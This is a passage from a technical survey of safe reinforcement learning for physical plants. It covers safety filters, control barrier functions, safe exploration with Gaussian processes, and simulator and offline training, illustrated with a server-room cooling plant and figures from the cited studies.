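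In their experiments, a simulated ball or spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. After each training episode, the team ran an evaluation episode and counted violations. With the safety layer, no violations occurred in ten runs on each of four tasks. A penalty in the reward did not prevent violations at any of the six warning distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing first.

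However, Dalal and colleagues first collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and an episode ended whenever the object broke a limit. A real plant would need existing records, or a fallback controller that takes over well before the true limit. Records of steady operation may not be enough. When they held one random action throughout each episode instead of changing it at every step, the network predicted its data more accurately but the safety layer worked less well.

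The layer also looks only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues set its limits slightly inside the real walls to leave room for braking. They acknowledge that this relies on actions having fairly short-term effects. A small margin would not help a plant whose standby chiller takes fifteen minutes to start.

### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function is another way to make a machine brake in time. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a room at temperature T with a limit of 27 °C, the simplest candidate is h = 27 − T. The filter then permits only actions that satisfy

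dh/dt ≥ −λh,

where λ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The remaining margin can shrink, but only at a rate proportional to its size. If λ is 0.1 per minute, the room may warm by up to 0.2 °C per minute at 25 °C and 0.05 °C per minute at 26.5 °C. At 27 °C, it may not warm at all. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−λt), so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative.

Like the safety layer, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the proposal, usually with an optimisation program that can handle several limits at once. The guarantee fails if no available action satisfies the condition. At 26.9 °C, for example, the rule allows almost no warming, but the chillers may lack the capacity to prevent it. A valid barrier function therefore has to account for what the equipment can do, and finding one for a complicated plant can be hard.

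Robots add a complication because motors change a joint's acceleration directly but its position only later. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, therefore put the limits on acceleration. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q₊, their rule, at its fastest setting that avoids overshoot, is

acceleration ≤ −λ × velocity + (λ²/4)(q₊ − q).

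Suppose λ is 10 per second and the joint is moving towards its limit at 0.5 radians per second. At 0.4 radians from the limit, it may accelerate at up to 5 radians per second squared, but at 0.1 radians, it must decelerate at 2.5 radians per second squared or more.

At every control step, the filter finds accelerations that keep the robot within its limits on joint angle, speed, torque and the distance between body parts. In one version, it picks the accelerations whose motor torques are closest to those the policy requested. On a humanoid robot, the calculation took about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available for each step. The team also applied the filter to a real robot arm whose policy had been trained without limits. When they changed the arm's starting position, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered the hardware's safety shutdown, but with the filter the joint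 stayed within bounds.

### Looking several steps ahead

Predictive filters do not need a barrier formula worked out in advance, because they simulate the plant while it runs. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, use one that works as follows:

1. Simulate the proposed action, followed by a fallback controller for a fixed number of steps.
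2. If the simulated plant reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, without breaking a limit on the way, carry out the proposed action.
3. Otherwise, carry out the fallback controller's action.

For their simulated car, the final safe state is a standstill.

On the cooling plant, suppose the inlet air is at 26 °C and will keep warming by 0.06 °C per minute until the standby chiller is running. The policy proposes to leave that chiller off for another five minutes. If the fallback controller then started it, the air would warm for twenty minutes in total and reach 27.2 °C. The filter therefore starts the chiller now, and the temperature peaks at 26.9 °C. A filter that checked only the next five minutes would have predicted 26.3 °C and allowed the delay.

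The guarantee carries over from one step to the next because the filter accepts an action only after finding a safe way to continue, and it can fall back on that plan if it rejects the next proposal. The plant must start in a state where such a plan exists, and the model must be accurate. Other predictive filters search for a safe plan with the same kind of optimisation as MPC. Since the plan only has to be safe, their models can leave out electricity prices and anything else that affects only cost.

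Engineers can also calculate the whole safe set before the plant runs, so that the filter only has to look up whether an action would take the plant outside it. Oh and colleagues say exact calculation is practical only up to about six continuous state variables. With more variables, they approximate the set with a neural network, which gives up the formal guarantee.

### People as filters

Where no model exists, a person can check each action. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human watch a learner play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block disastrous moves. They then trained a neural network to imitate the human's decisions and take over the blocking. The network blocked every disaster in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where disasters were more varied, it cut deaths per frame by a factor of 50, but the learner found situations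 where the network failed to block disasters. Saunders and colleagues estimated that other Atari games would take years of human attention. Later robot-learning systems generally still rely on an operator to decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) transfers that decision to a second learned agent and keeps the human as a backup.

### When the filter's model is wrong

Proofs about a filter assume that its model covers what the plant can do. In experiments by Muraccioli and colleagues, the humanoid's actual weight differed from the weight in its official model by over 8 kg, more than 10% of its body weight. The team improved the model by hand and added a program that estimates unexplained forces from the robot's movements. They then tested the filter on a walking policy that had already been trained with limits on joint position and torque. One version of the filter stayed as close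 as possible to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would produce. The table shows violations per second on the real robot.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, closest torques | Filter, closest accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| All limits | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

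In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, both versions of the filter prevented every violation. On the real robot, the better one prevented 92% of them. Most of that reduction was in torque-limit violations, which a controller can also prevent by capping each motor command. Joint-speed violations depend on how the body moves, and one version reduced them by about a quarter while the other increased them by about a quarter.

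Muraccioli and colleagues also show that if the joint's true acceleration stays within δ of the predicted value, its speed can exceed the limit by at most δ/λ. Similarly, if the cooling plant's room can warm 0.02 °C per minute faster than the model predicts and λ is 0.1 per minute, the temperature can exceed the filter's limit by at most 0.2 °C. The engineer can then set that limit at 26.8 °C to keep the room at or below 27 °C. This works only if someone knows the largest possible error and the chillers can deliver the cooling that the filter requires.

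A shield can fail abruptly when the plant behaves in a way that its model excludes. In the safety game that Alshiekh and colleagues set up, any such behaviour counts as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work on plants that match the model. If a burst pipe drains the tank at 3 litres per second, the tank no longer matches the model, and the shield permits every action from then on. A practical design would need to detect the mismatch and hand control to something else.

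Sometimes no action satisfies all the limits. In simulated walking on uneven ground, the humanoid's filter had such conflicts at rates of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. It then either damped the joints or went back to the policy with capped torques, and neither option has a formal guarantee. A filter also protects only against the failures its designers listed. The humanoid's limits did not include staying upright. In a simulated stress test at high walking speed on flat ground, both versions eliminated all violations of the limits, but the robot fell over in every trial, typically after about three seconds.

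Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the main drawback of shielding is that it needs a model. But any method meant to guarantee safety from the first step needs some outside knowledge, and a filter at least keeps that knowledge in a separate model that plant engineers can inspect and test.

### Effects on learning

A filter can also make learning harder. In the earlier example, the safety layer lowers every proposal above 1.2 degrees to 1.2. Proposals of 2 and 10 produce the same temperature and the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 2 was closer to being acceptable. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

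The effect depends on how the designer connects the filter to the learning algorithm. They can treat the filter as part of the plant, which leaves the algorithm unchanged, but the learner then has to discover from experience that all proposals beyond the limit are worth the same. Alternatively, they can make the filter the last layer of the policy network, as Dalal and colleagues did. The algorithm then calculates how a small change in the network's proposal would change the action carried out. For proposals above 1.2, the action would not change, so these proposals give the network no direction in which to improve. When an action has several settings, only the part of the learning signal that points directly towards or away from the limit disappears.

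A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. A proposal of 10 then receives eleven times the penalty of a proposal of 2, because the corrections are 8.8 and 0.8. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy, but that with suitable remedies this arrangement could match or outperform the other. They also cite earlier experiments, including some on real quadrotors, in which proportional penalties improved learning. But penalties do not always help. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only learner to find the best path received no penalty for overruled moves and ranked three moves at each step, so the shield could pick the highest-ranked safe one.

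Slower learning would matter less if the final policy were just as good. Oh and colleagues prove that it can be. Let Ω* be the plant's largest safe set. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is also in Ω*. A perfect filter has two properties:

- It always outputs a safe action.
- It never changes an action that is already safe.

Their theorem has three parts, all of which assume a perfect filter. The plant never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learner proposes. Any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place, as long as its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, are met. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered problem, running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best that any never-failing policy can achieve.

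The third claim follows from comparing two equations for V(s), the best return available from state s. If the learner may choose only safe actions,

V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s,a) + γ E V(s′)],

where E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. If the learner may propose anything but the filter φ changes a into φ(s,a),

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s,φ(s,a)) + γ E V(s′)],

where s′ now follows from the filtered action. A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions alone, so both equations take the maximum over exactly the same set of executed actions. They are therefore the same equation, and because γ is below 1, it has only one bounded solution.

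The main conditions are:

- Every training run starts inside Ω*, which must not be empty.
- The plant's behaviour and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change.
- The operator keeps the same filter in place after training.

The last condition also matters in practice. Oh and colleagues cite studies in which a controller that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so control switched rapidly between the controller and the filter. On a chiller, this could cause repeated compressor starts.

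The theorem counters the claim that filtering inherently makes the final policy worse, but it compares that policy only with others that never fail. A policy that allowed an occasional overheated step might save more electricity. The theorem also does not cover the speed of learning, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work, so it is compatible with the problems that Markgraf and colleagues describe.

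The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect. Suppose a filter allows for errors in its model by capping the increase in water temperature at 0.8 degrees when 1.2 would be safe. By the same proof, the learner would approach the best policy that this stricter filter permits, and the plant would lose any savings available between 0.8 and 1.2. A less accurate model requires a larger margin, which reduces performance further. Chiller fouling violates the assumption of an unchanging plant, and so does updating the filter during training. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no state is certain to be safe, so Ω* is empty and the theorem does not apply. To use it, engineers would first have to assume some maximum heat load or sensor error.

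In simulations by Oh and colleagues of approximate filters, the predictive filter recorded no violations, and policies using it earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered alternatives. The team counted violations over 100,000 to 150,000 steps, but the filter's fallback policy had already been trained for 2 million steps in simulation, where failures did no damage. This earlier training kept the learner safe from its first step.

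## Exploring only where safety is already established

A safety filter needs a model of the machine, and only the machine itself can provide fully accurate data. A simulated cooling plant may have the wrong pipe lengths, and its chillers will not foul the way the real ones do. One solution is to let the controller learn on the real plant but restrict it to settings and actions that existing evidence shows to be safe. The permitted range widens as each trial adds evidence.

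If chilled water at 7 °C is known to keep the servers cool and warmer water would save power, a careful engineer tries 7.5 °C and checks the air temperature before deciding whether to go higher. The methods below automate this procedure. They differ mainly in what counts as evidence that a setting is safe.

### Acting only when a fallback controller can recover

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wrote *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* with gas turbines in mind. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber can start to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from it. A state is critical if recovery is still possible but at least one action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.

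Their simulated turbine can earn a high reward in a supercritical state. Fuel f lies between 0 and 1 and can change by at most 0.05 per step. Each step multiplies the humming h by 2f, subject to a small minimum, so humming grows whenever f is above 0.5. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and a reward below −1 is fatal. With f at 0.9 and h at 5, the reward is 2.3, about twice what the best policy earns on average. But even if the controller cuts the fuel by the full 0.05 at every step, humming climbs to 8.5 and then 13.6, and the reward drops to −4.7.

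To avoid such states, the method uses a safety function and a fallback controller, which Hans and colleagues call a backup policy. For each action, the safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took that action and then handed over to the fallback controller. The learner may try the action only if this estimate stays above the threshold. If it reaches an unfamiliar state where it cannot pick a safe action, the fallback controller takes over and returns the system to familiar states. The predictive filter described earlier makes a similar check, but it uses a model instead of a safety function learned from earlier trials.

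Where a plant has no suitable controller to fall back on, Hans and colleagues train one to maximise the worst reward still to come, instead of the sum of rewards:

Q(s,a) = min over s′ of min[r, max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)].

The learner then explores outwards in levels, trying every permitted action in the states of one level before it moves on to the states those actions uncovered.

In two experiments, the learner explored most of the safe region without a fatal transition. One experiment used a simple fallback rule that adds fuel up to 0.4 and cuts it above that. The other used a fallback controller learned from 324 recorded transitions. The learned controller was less safe, so the safety function ruled out more actions and the learner explored a smaller region. The data from each experiment was still good enough to train a policy that matched the best possible average reward.

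The simulation had only two state variables, three actions and no randomness, and Hans and colleagues left errors in the safety function as an open question. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the method relies on a best estimate of how the plant behaves and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel start from a belief, which assigns a probability to every plausible version of the world. Their learner has a home state, such as a helicopter standing safely on the ground. They call a policy δ-safe if, were someone to recall the learner at a random time, a return policy could bring it home with probability at least δ. In symbols, with the outer average taken over the belief,

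E[P(the return policy reaches home from the state at recall)] ≥ δ.

The learner does not know which version of the environment is real, so it needs a single return policy that does well across its whole belief. For example, a robot in a room with two exits may know that exactly one leads home without knowing which one to take.

The designer also cannot average the versions and plan for the result. Suppose a rover faces a slope that it can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. Averaging turns this into a slope on which each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying would always get home eventually, when in fact it has a 50% chance of being stuck permanently.

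Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in practical time as the problem grows. Even thirty squares of unknown ground, each either passable or impassable, allow more than a billion possible maps.

Moldovan and Abbeel plan on the average map but subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. If a move has probability p of being possible, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. For p = 0.8, this is 0.32. On the average map, the rover needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the penalties add up to 0.4 and the estimated chance of getting home is 0.6, below the true chance of 0.8. They prove that the estimate never exceeds the true value, so a policy that passes the stricter test is also safe by the original definition. However, the test also rejects some safe policies.

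The problem then splits into two that existing methods can solve. The first is an ordinary Markov decision process whose solution gives the best policy for returning home and the estimated chance of doing so from each state. The second is a constrained Markov decision process, solvable by linear programming, whose solution is the most informative exploration policy that keeps that chance above δ. The learner solves both again after every step because each observation changes its belief.

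The test used a simulated rover and height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and be unable to get out. The table shows how much the rover's exploration reduced the entropy (statistical uncertainty) of its height map in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Average planning time per step |
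|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unrestricted rover soon drove into a crater and stayed there, so the cautious rovers also learned more here. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average map without the penalties did as badly as the unrestricted one.

A 2% chance of being unable to return is still high for an industrial plant. Being able to return also doesn't guarantee staying within limits, since a server room can overheat and then cool down again. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can instead cap the probability of leaving a safe set, but someone has to define that set first.

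### Widening a range of settings with SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies a simpler problem in which the learner repeatedly picks a fixed setting and measures the result. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, does not have to plan through a sequence of states, which allows stronger guarantees.

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to predict the results of untried settings. This statistical model gives a mean and a standard deviation for the result at each setting. The standard deviation is small near measured settings and grows with distance from them. The designer chooses the model's kernel, a formula for how similar the results at neighbouring settings should be.

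Suppose each trial on the cooling plant holds the chilled water at one temperature and records the warmest air entering the servers. The limit is 27 °C, and the algorithm certifies a setting as safe if the predicted air temperature plus two standard deviations is no higher than that. For water at 10 °C, the model predicts 25.8 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The upper bound is 26.6 °C, so the algorithm certifies the setting. For water at 11 °C, the model predicts 26.3 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The bound is 27.3 °C, so the controller may not try the setting, even though it would probably be safe. Further trials at 10 °C leave the prediction for 11 °C unchanged but cut its standard deviation to 0.3 °C. The bound falls to 26.9 °C, so the controller may now try 11 °C for the first time.

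Sui and colleagues describe this rule as a variant. Their main version uses a limit on how steeply the result can change between settings. If the air can warm by at most 0.8 °C per degree of water temperature, an upper bound of 26.6 °C at one setting certifies as safe every setting up to half a degree warmer, since the air there can reach at most 27 °C.

Each round of SafeOpt has five steps:

1. Update the Gaussian process with the latest measurement.
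2. Work out the safe set, meaning every setting that the data now certify.
3. Within it, find the settings that could enlarge it, where a favourable result would certify at least one new setting.
4. Also find the settings that may be the best. If one setting is sure to use at most 95 kW, a setting that might use anywhere from 90 to 100 kW is still a candidate, but one in the range 97 to 105 kW is not.
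5. From these two groups, try the setting whose result is most uncertain.

Sui and colleagues use a single quantity to measure both reward and safety. The cooling plant needs separate models for power and temperature, which later versions of the algorithm allow.

A simpler method would leave out the third step. In tests on 100 randomly generated functions, a method that always picked the most promising certified setting sometimes got stuck because it didn't try poor settings at the edge of the safe set, which had better ones beyond them.

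If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt will, with high probability, try only safe settings and come within a chosen tolerance of the best reachable one. A setting is reachable if the algorithm could certify it as safe step by step from where it started. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on existing records of film ratings and of muscle responses in rats with spinal cord injuries. It rarely made an unsafe choice, while an unrestricted optimiser soon did.

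The method has since run on large, expensive machines. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) used a variant that also limits how far the settings may move between trials. They tuned up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints at two Swiss facilities, the SwissFEL free-electron laser and the HIPA proton accelerator, and report promising results on both. This is good evidence that the method works for tuning fixed settings, but a cooling controller that responds to load and weather has much more to learn.

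### From settings to whole policies

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends SafeOpt to problems with states and requires that the agent can always return to states known to be safe. It needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method but assumes a finite number of states and deterministic transitions.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for continuous states and larger policies. The paper points out that SafeOpt-family methods, which keep an explicit safe set of policies, are limited to policies with few parameters, such as PID controllers. The ActSafe algorithm instead learns a model of the plant and tracks every model consistent with the data. A policy is considered safe if its expected cost stays within the limit under the worst of these models. In the first stage, the algorithm runs whichever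 safe policy is expected to visit the least understood states and actions. In the second, it looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

The theorem assumes that the plant's behaviour and the cost change smoothly, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that at least one safe policy is available at the start. Under these conditions, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit with high probability, but the limit applies only to the average cost. The theorem's upper bound on the number of training episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length. For a day-long episode of five-minute steps, that factor alone is about 6 × 10¹⁴.

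With Gaussian processes, ActSafe never broke the safety limits while learning two small simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that relied on the average model broke the limits but ended with a higher reward. For simulated robots that steer by camera images, As and colleagues switched to neural networks. They considered it impractical to ensure safety when the networks start from random weights, so they allowed 200,000 steps of initial data collection with no safety requirement. After that, ActSafe broke its limits much less than the methods it was compared with. The initial steps made up under 5% of the data, but a cooling plant that takes one step every five minutes would need almost two years to complete them.

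Searching for the worst of infinitely many models is intractable, so ActSafe approximates it in practice. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a finite number of randomly drawn models. A policy must meet the limit, with a margin, in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the real plant, and the margin covers the remaining difference. The method also drops the separate exploration stage. The learner seeks reward from the start, but each policy must be expected to gather a minimum amount of information. Learning ends when no safe policy can meet that minimum.

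The number of samples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten variables, a modest allowance for error in the starting model (B = 2 in Vignola and colleagues' notation) and a 5% chance of failure, it exceeds a billion. They report that far fewer are enough in practice.

They also tested the idea on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle, making 60 control decisions per second. The car began with a policy and a model trained on recorded drives. Over three repetitions of the experiment, it improved on that policy and stayed within its limit on collision damage throughout, while a version that used only the average prediction caused more damage. The car's models were neural networks, which the proof does not cover. The method also learns in separate episodes, so someone has to put the car back at the start each time, and a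 cooling plant can't be reset this way.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, take a stricter line and never widen the tested region. A behaviour policy, such as a randomised version of an existing controller, collects all the data, and the team assumes that it never leaves the safe set. The algorithm then estimates Q(s,a), the return that follows each action, and the final policy is

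π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, with a little extra probability spread over all actions so that none has zero probability, and λ sets how closely the new policy must follow it. If there are two actions and the behaviour policy takes one of them 0.1% of the time, the new policy will favour that action only if its estimated return exceeds the other's by about 7λ. This discourages actions whose value looks high only because nobody has tried them, but doesn't forbid them.

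Lim and colleagues tested the method only on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid world, and on balancing a pole on a cart. On the grid, it learned faster than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy. With the pole, it did well when the behaviour policy was good. When the actions were continuous and they had to imitate that policy from recorded data, the result was too cautious and performed poorly. The safety of training depends entirely on the assumption about the behaviour policy, so the method is limited by the quality of the plant's existing controller.

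### The smoothness assumption

All the guarantees built on Gaussian processes require the designer to state in advance how irregular the plant's behaviour can be, usually by giving an upper bound B on its RKHS norm. This norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply relative to the kernel.

This bound helps to determine how many standard deviations the algorithm must add. The two in the cooling example are a rule of thumb. SafeOpt's original theorem uses √β, where

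β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

t is the number of trials, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and γ measures how much the trials can reveal. After ten trials, with δ at 5% and γ at only 1, this comes to more than 200 standard deviations. The formula that Vignola and colleagues use gives about 5 for the same γ and δ with B at 2. Even then, the bound for water at 10 °C would be 27.9 °C, and the setting that looked safe at two deviations would fail.

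Users therefore tend to pick a smaller multiplier by judgement. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that such shortcuts can lead to significant violations of the bounds even in easy cases. A rigorous formula avoids these shortcuts but still contains B. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that nobody can currently derive B from what engineers realistically know. If B is too low, the algorithm may try unsafe settings. If it is far too high, the uncertainty bands become so wide that the algorithm cannot certify any new settings as safe. The 2025 paper concludes that nobody can ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

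Researchers have responded in two ways. One is to estimate the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the complete algorithm, whereas earlier work had covered only the estimate. The other approach, used by the LosBO algorithm discussed in the 2025 critique, is to base safety on a limit on how steeply the result can change. Engineers are more likely to know such a limit because it has physical units, such as degrees of air temperature per degree of water temperature.

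Both replies still need an assumption about settings that nobody has tried. A centrifugal chiller can run smoothly as its flow falls and then surge, meaning that the flow through the compressor abruptly reverses. Measurements from the smooth range give little warning of surge. Engineers who know where it begins should exclude that region and let the algorithm explore the rest.

### Scale, gaps and a safe place to start

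*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* points out that most of these methods check a grid of possible settings, and proposes a criterion that works directly on continuous ranges. With ten levels for each of 16 parameters, a grid would have 10¹⁶ points. ActSafe and the sampling method avoid the grid by using neural networks, but the proof then no longer applies.

Gaps in the safe region are a more basic limitation. Suppose a pump is safe up to 60% speed, vibrates dangerously between 60% and 70%, and runs safely and most efficiently at 75%. A method that widens its range in small certified steps will stop at 60%. Sui et al. and Vignola et al. both acknowledge this limitation, promising a near-optimal result only within the part of the safe region connected to the starting point. If 75% is already known to be safe, an engineer can supply it as a second starting point.

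SafeOpt's safe set also never shrinks, because the algorithm assumes that a measurement stays valid. On a cooling plant, a water temperature certified in April may be too warm in July or after the chillers have fouled. To account for this, the model would have to include weather and wear as inputs, which again raises the number of dimensions.

A working plant can supply the safe starting settings that SafeOpt needs, but a neural-network policy also requires initial knowledge of the plant's dynamics. As and colleagues suggest taking the initial safe policies from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. The race car needed recorded drives before it could learn safely on the track.

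## Keeping trial and error off the machine: simulators and recorded data

A simulator or a set of records that can supply a safe starting policy may also be able to supply the finished one. The learner then makes all its mistakes away from the plant, so the weekly chiller trip in the epsilon-greedy example would happen inside a computer. Engineers connect the policy to the plant only after freezing it, which means they stop changing its network and switch off its random moves.

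Training also needs more data than most plants can provide. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm on about 100 million simulated steps, which took eight hours on a 100-core cluster. A cooling plant that takes one step every five minutes would need about 950 years to take as many.

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) treats running partly trained policies on production chemical plants as infeasible for safety and economic reasons. That leaves three options: training in a physics simulator, directly on the plant's records, or in a simulator built from those records.

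### Training in a simulator with randomised physics

Every simulator contains errors, and a policy trained in just one can come to depend on them. Domain randomisation trains the policy in many slightly different simulators instead:

1. Build a simulator with adjustable physical properties.
2. Choose a plausible range for each property. For the cooling plant, these might include chiller capacity, pipe length and sensor delay.
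3. At the start of each training run, draw a random value for each property.
4. Improve the policy on these runs with an ordinary learning algorithm.
5. Freeze the policy and connect it to the machine.

The policy maximises its expected return in the simulator, averaged over the simulator properties μ drawn in step 3.

Peng and colleagues tested this on an arm that had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 properties, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its default), the puck's friction, the sensor noise and the time between actions. They did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands. The policy never received the values of μ, but one version had a memory of past states and actions from which it could infer how the arm and puck were behaving. The table shows the share of trials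 in which the puck ended on target. All the simulated trials used randomised physics.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised training, with memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Randomised training, last eight steps as input | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Randomised training, current state only | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| No randomisation, current state only | 0.51 | 0 | 10 |

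The trials are few, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the top and bottom rows. The team also retrained the best policy with one property fixed at a time. Success on the real arm fell to 0.64 with fixed segment masses, 0.29 with a fixed time between actions and 0.25 without sensor noise. On this task, at least, varying the time between actions and adding sensor noise in training mattered more than varying the arm's mass.

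Averaging over simulators, like limiting average cost, can hide rare failures. A policy that saves power in 95% of the simulated cooling plants and overheats the other 5% may have the highest average return, and the real plant may behave like one of those 5%. Failure mattered less in the work by Peng and colleagues, where a failed trial only misplaced a puck. One alternative, adversarial training, adds a second learner that applies disturbances to make the policy fail, so the policy must learn to handle bad cases as well as typical ones.

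### Learning from the plant's records

Durkin and colleagues prefer recorded data to simulators for chemical plants. Detailed simulators are expensive to build and maintain, so most processes don't have one, and the existing ones run slowly. Most plants do keep records of what their controllers did.

The simplest use of these records is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions and ignores reward. Its errors can compound, because one wrong action may take the plant to a state that the records don't cover, where the network is more likely to go wrong again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) cites a theorem in which the bound on mistakes in a run of H steps grows with H²ε, where ε is the network's error rate on states like those in the records. For a day of 288 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, H²ε is about 83. The bound would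 grow only with Hε, which is about 0.3, if an expert could also label the correct action in every state that the learned policy reached, but collecting those states requires running the policy on the plant.

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so it can try to improve on the old controller. Q-learning, for example, trains its estimate Q(s,a) of the return from action a in state s towards the target

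r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

The maximum covers every available action, including those never tried in state s′. Suppose the records contain chilled water only at 7 °C and 8 °C, with true returns of 50 and 52. A network that extends this trend estimates 60 for water at 12 °C, which would actually overheat the room and return 20. The target then uses 60 instead of 52, so with γ at 0.99 the estimate for the previous step is almost 8 too high, and the error passes back through earlier steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes: the maximum favours the most over-optimistic estimate, and the chosen action may lie outside the data. An offline learner cannot try 12 °C and correct its estimate, as a learner on the live plant would, so its policy may first try 12 °C after release.

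Pessimism is the usual remedy. Conservative Q-learning pushes down the estimates for actions outside the records. If it lowered the estimate for 12 °C from 60 to 45, the learner would choose 8 °C. Other methods add a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. Implicit Q-learning, one of the methods that Durkin and colleagues tested, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It replaces the maximum with a value V(s) that it fits by minimising the average over recorded actions of

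|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, so a τ of 0.9 gives errors from values above V nine times the weight of errors from values below it. If 7 °C and 8 °C are equally common in the records, V is 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 50 = 51.8. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 52, the value of the best recorded action, and the imaginary 60 is never used.

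This caution can make the learner miss better settings. If water at 9 °C were both safe and worth 54, a strongly pessimistic learner would probably never find out. Levine and colleagues point out that any policy close to the old controller may be much worse than the best policy the data could support. A learner can get little from the records of a plant whose operators have held the same settings for years.

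Durkin and colleagues simulated a polymerisation reactor starting up and switching between grades of product, and generated training data by running simple feedback controllers with random tunings. Policies trained offline on this data tended to settle away from the target and performed worse near it, so the team added a correction at deployment. A second network assigns a penalty to each possible action. The penalty is by design a convex function of the action, so small steps that reduce it lead towards a single minimum. The corrected policies could outperform conventional control and stayed stable in all three scenarios. But the correction network is also trained offline, so it may be least reliable in unfamiliar states, where correction matters most.

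### Building a simulator from the records

A third option is to learn how the plant behaves and train the policy inside the learned model. A single network would have the same problem as Q-learning, because the policy would seek out states for which the model wrongly predicts high rewards. Designers can use an ensemble of models to find such states:

1. Train several networks, each with different random starting weights, to predict the next state from the recorded states and actions.
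2. Start a simulated run from a recorded state and let the policy act, using the networks to predict what follows.
3. At each step, measure how much the networks disagree, and subtract a penalty proportional to the disagreement from the reward.
4. Train the policy on these penalised runs, then freeze it.

*Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021) describes a general approach in which uncertain predictions earn less reward. In a cooling system, three networks might predict inlet air at 25.9, 26.0 and 26.1 °C for water at 8 °C, but 25.5, 27.5 and 29 °C for water at 12 °C. Because the predictions for 12 °C water differ more, the penalty would steer the policy away from it.

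The networks can agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same records. If those records contain no compressor surge, every network may fail to predict one.

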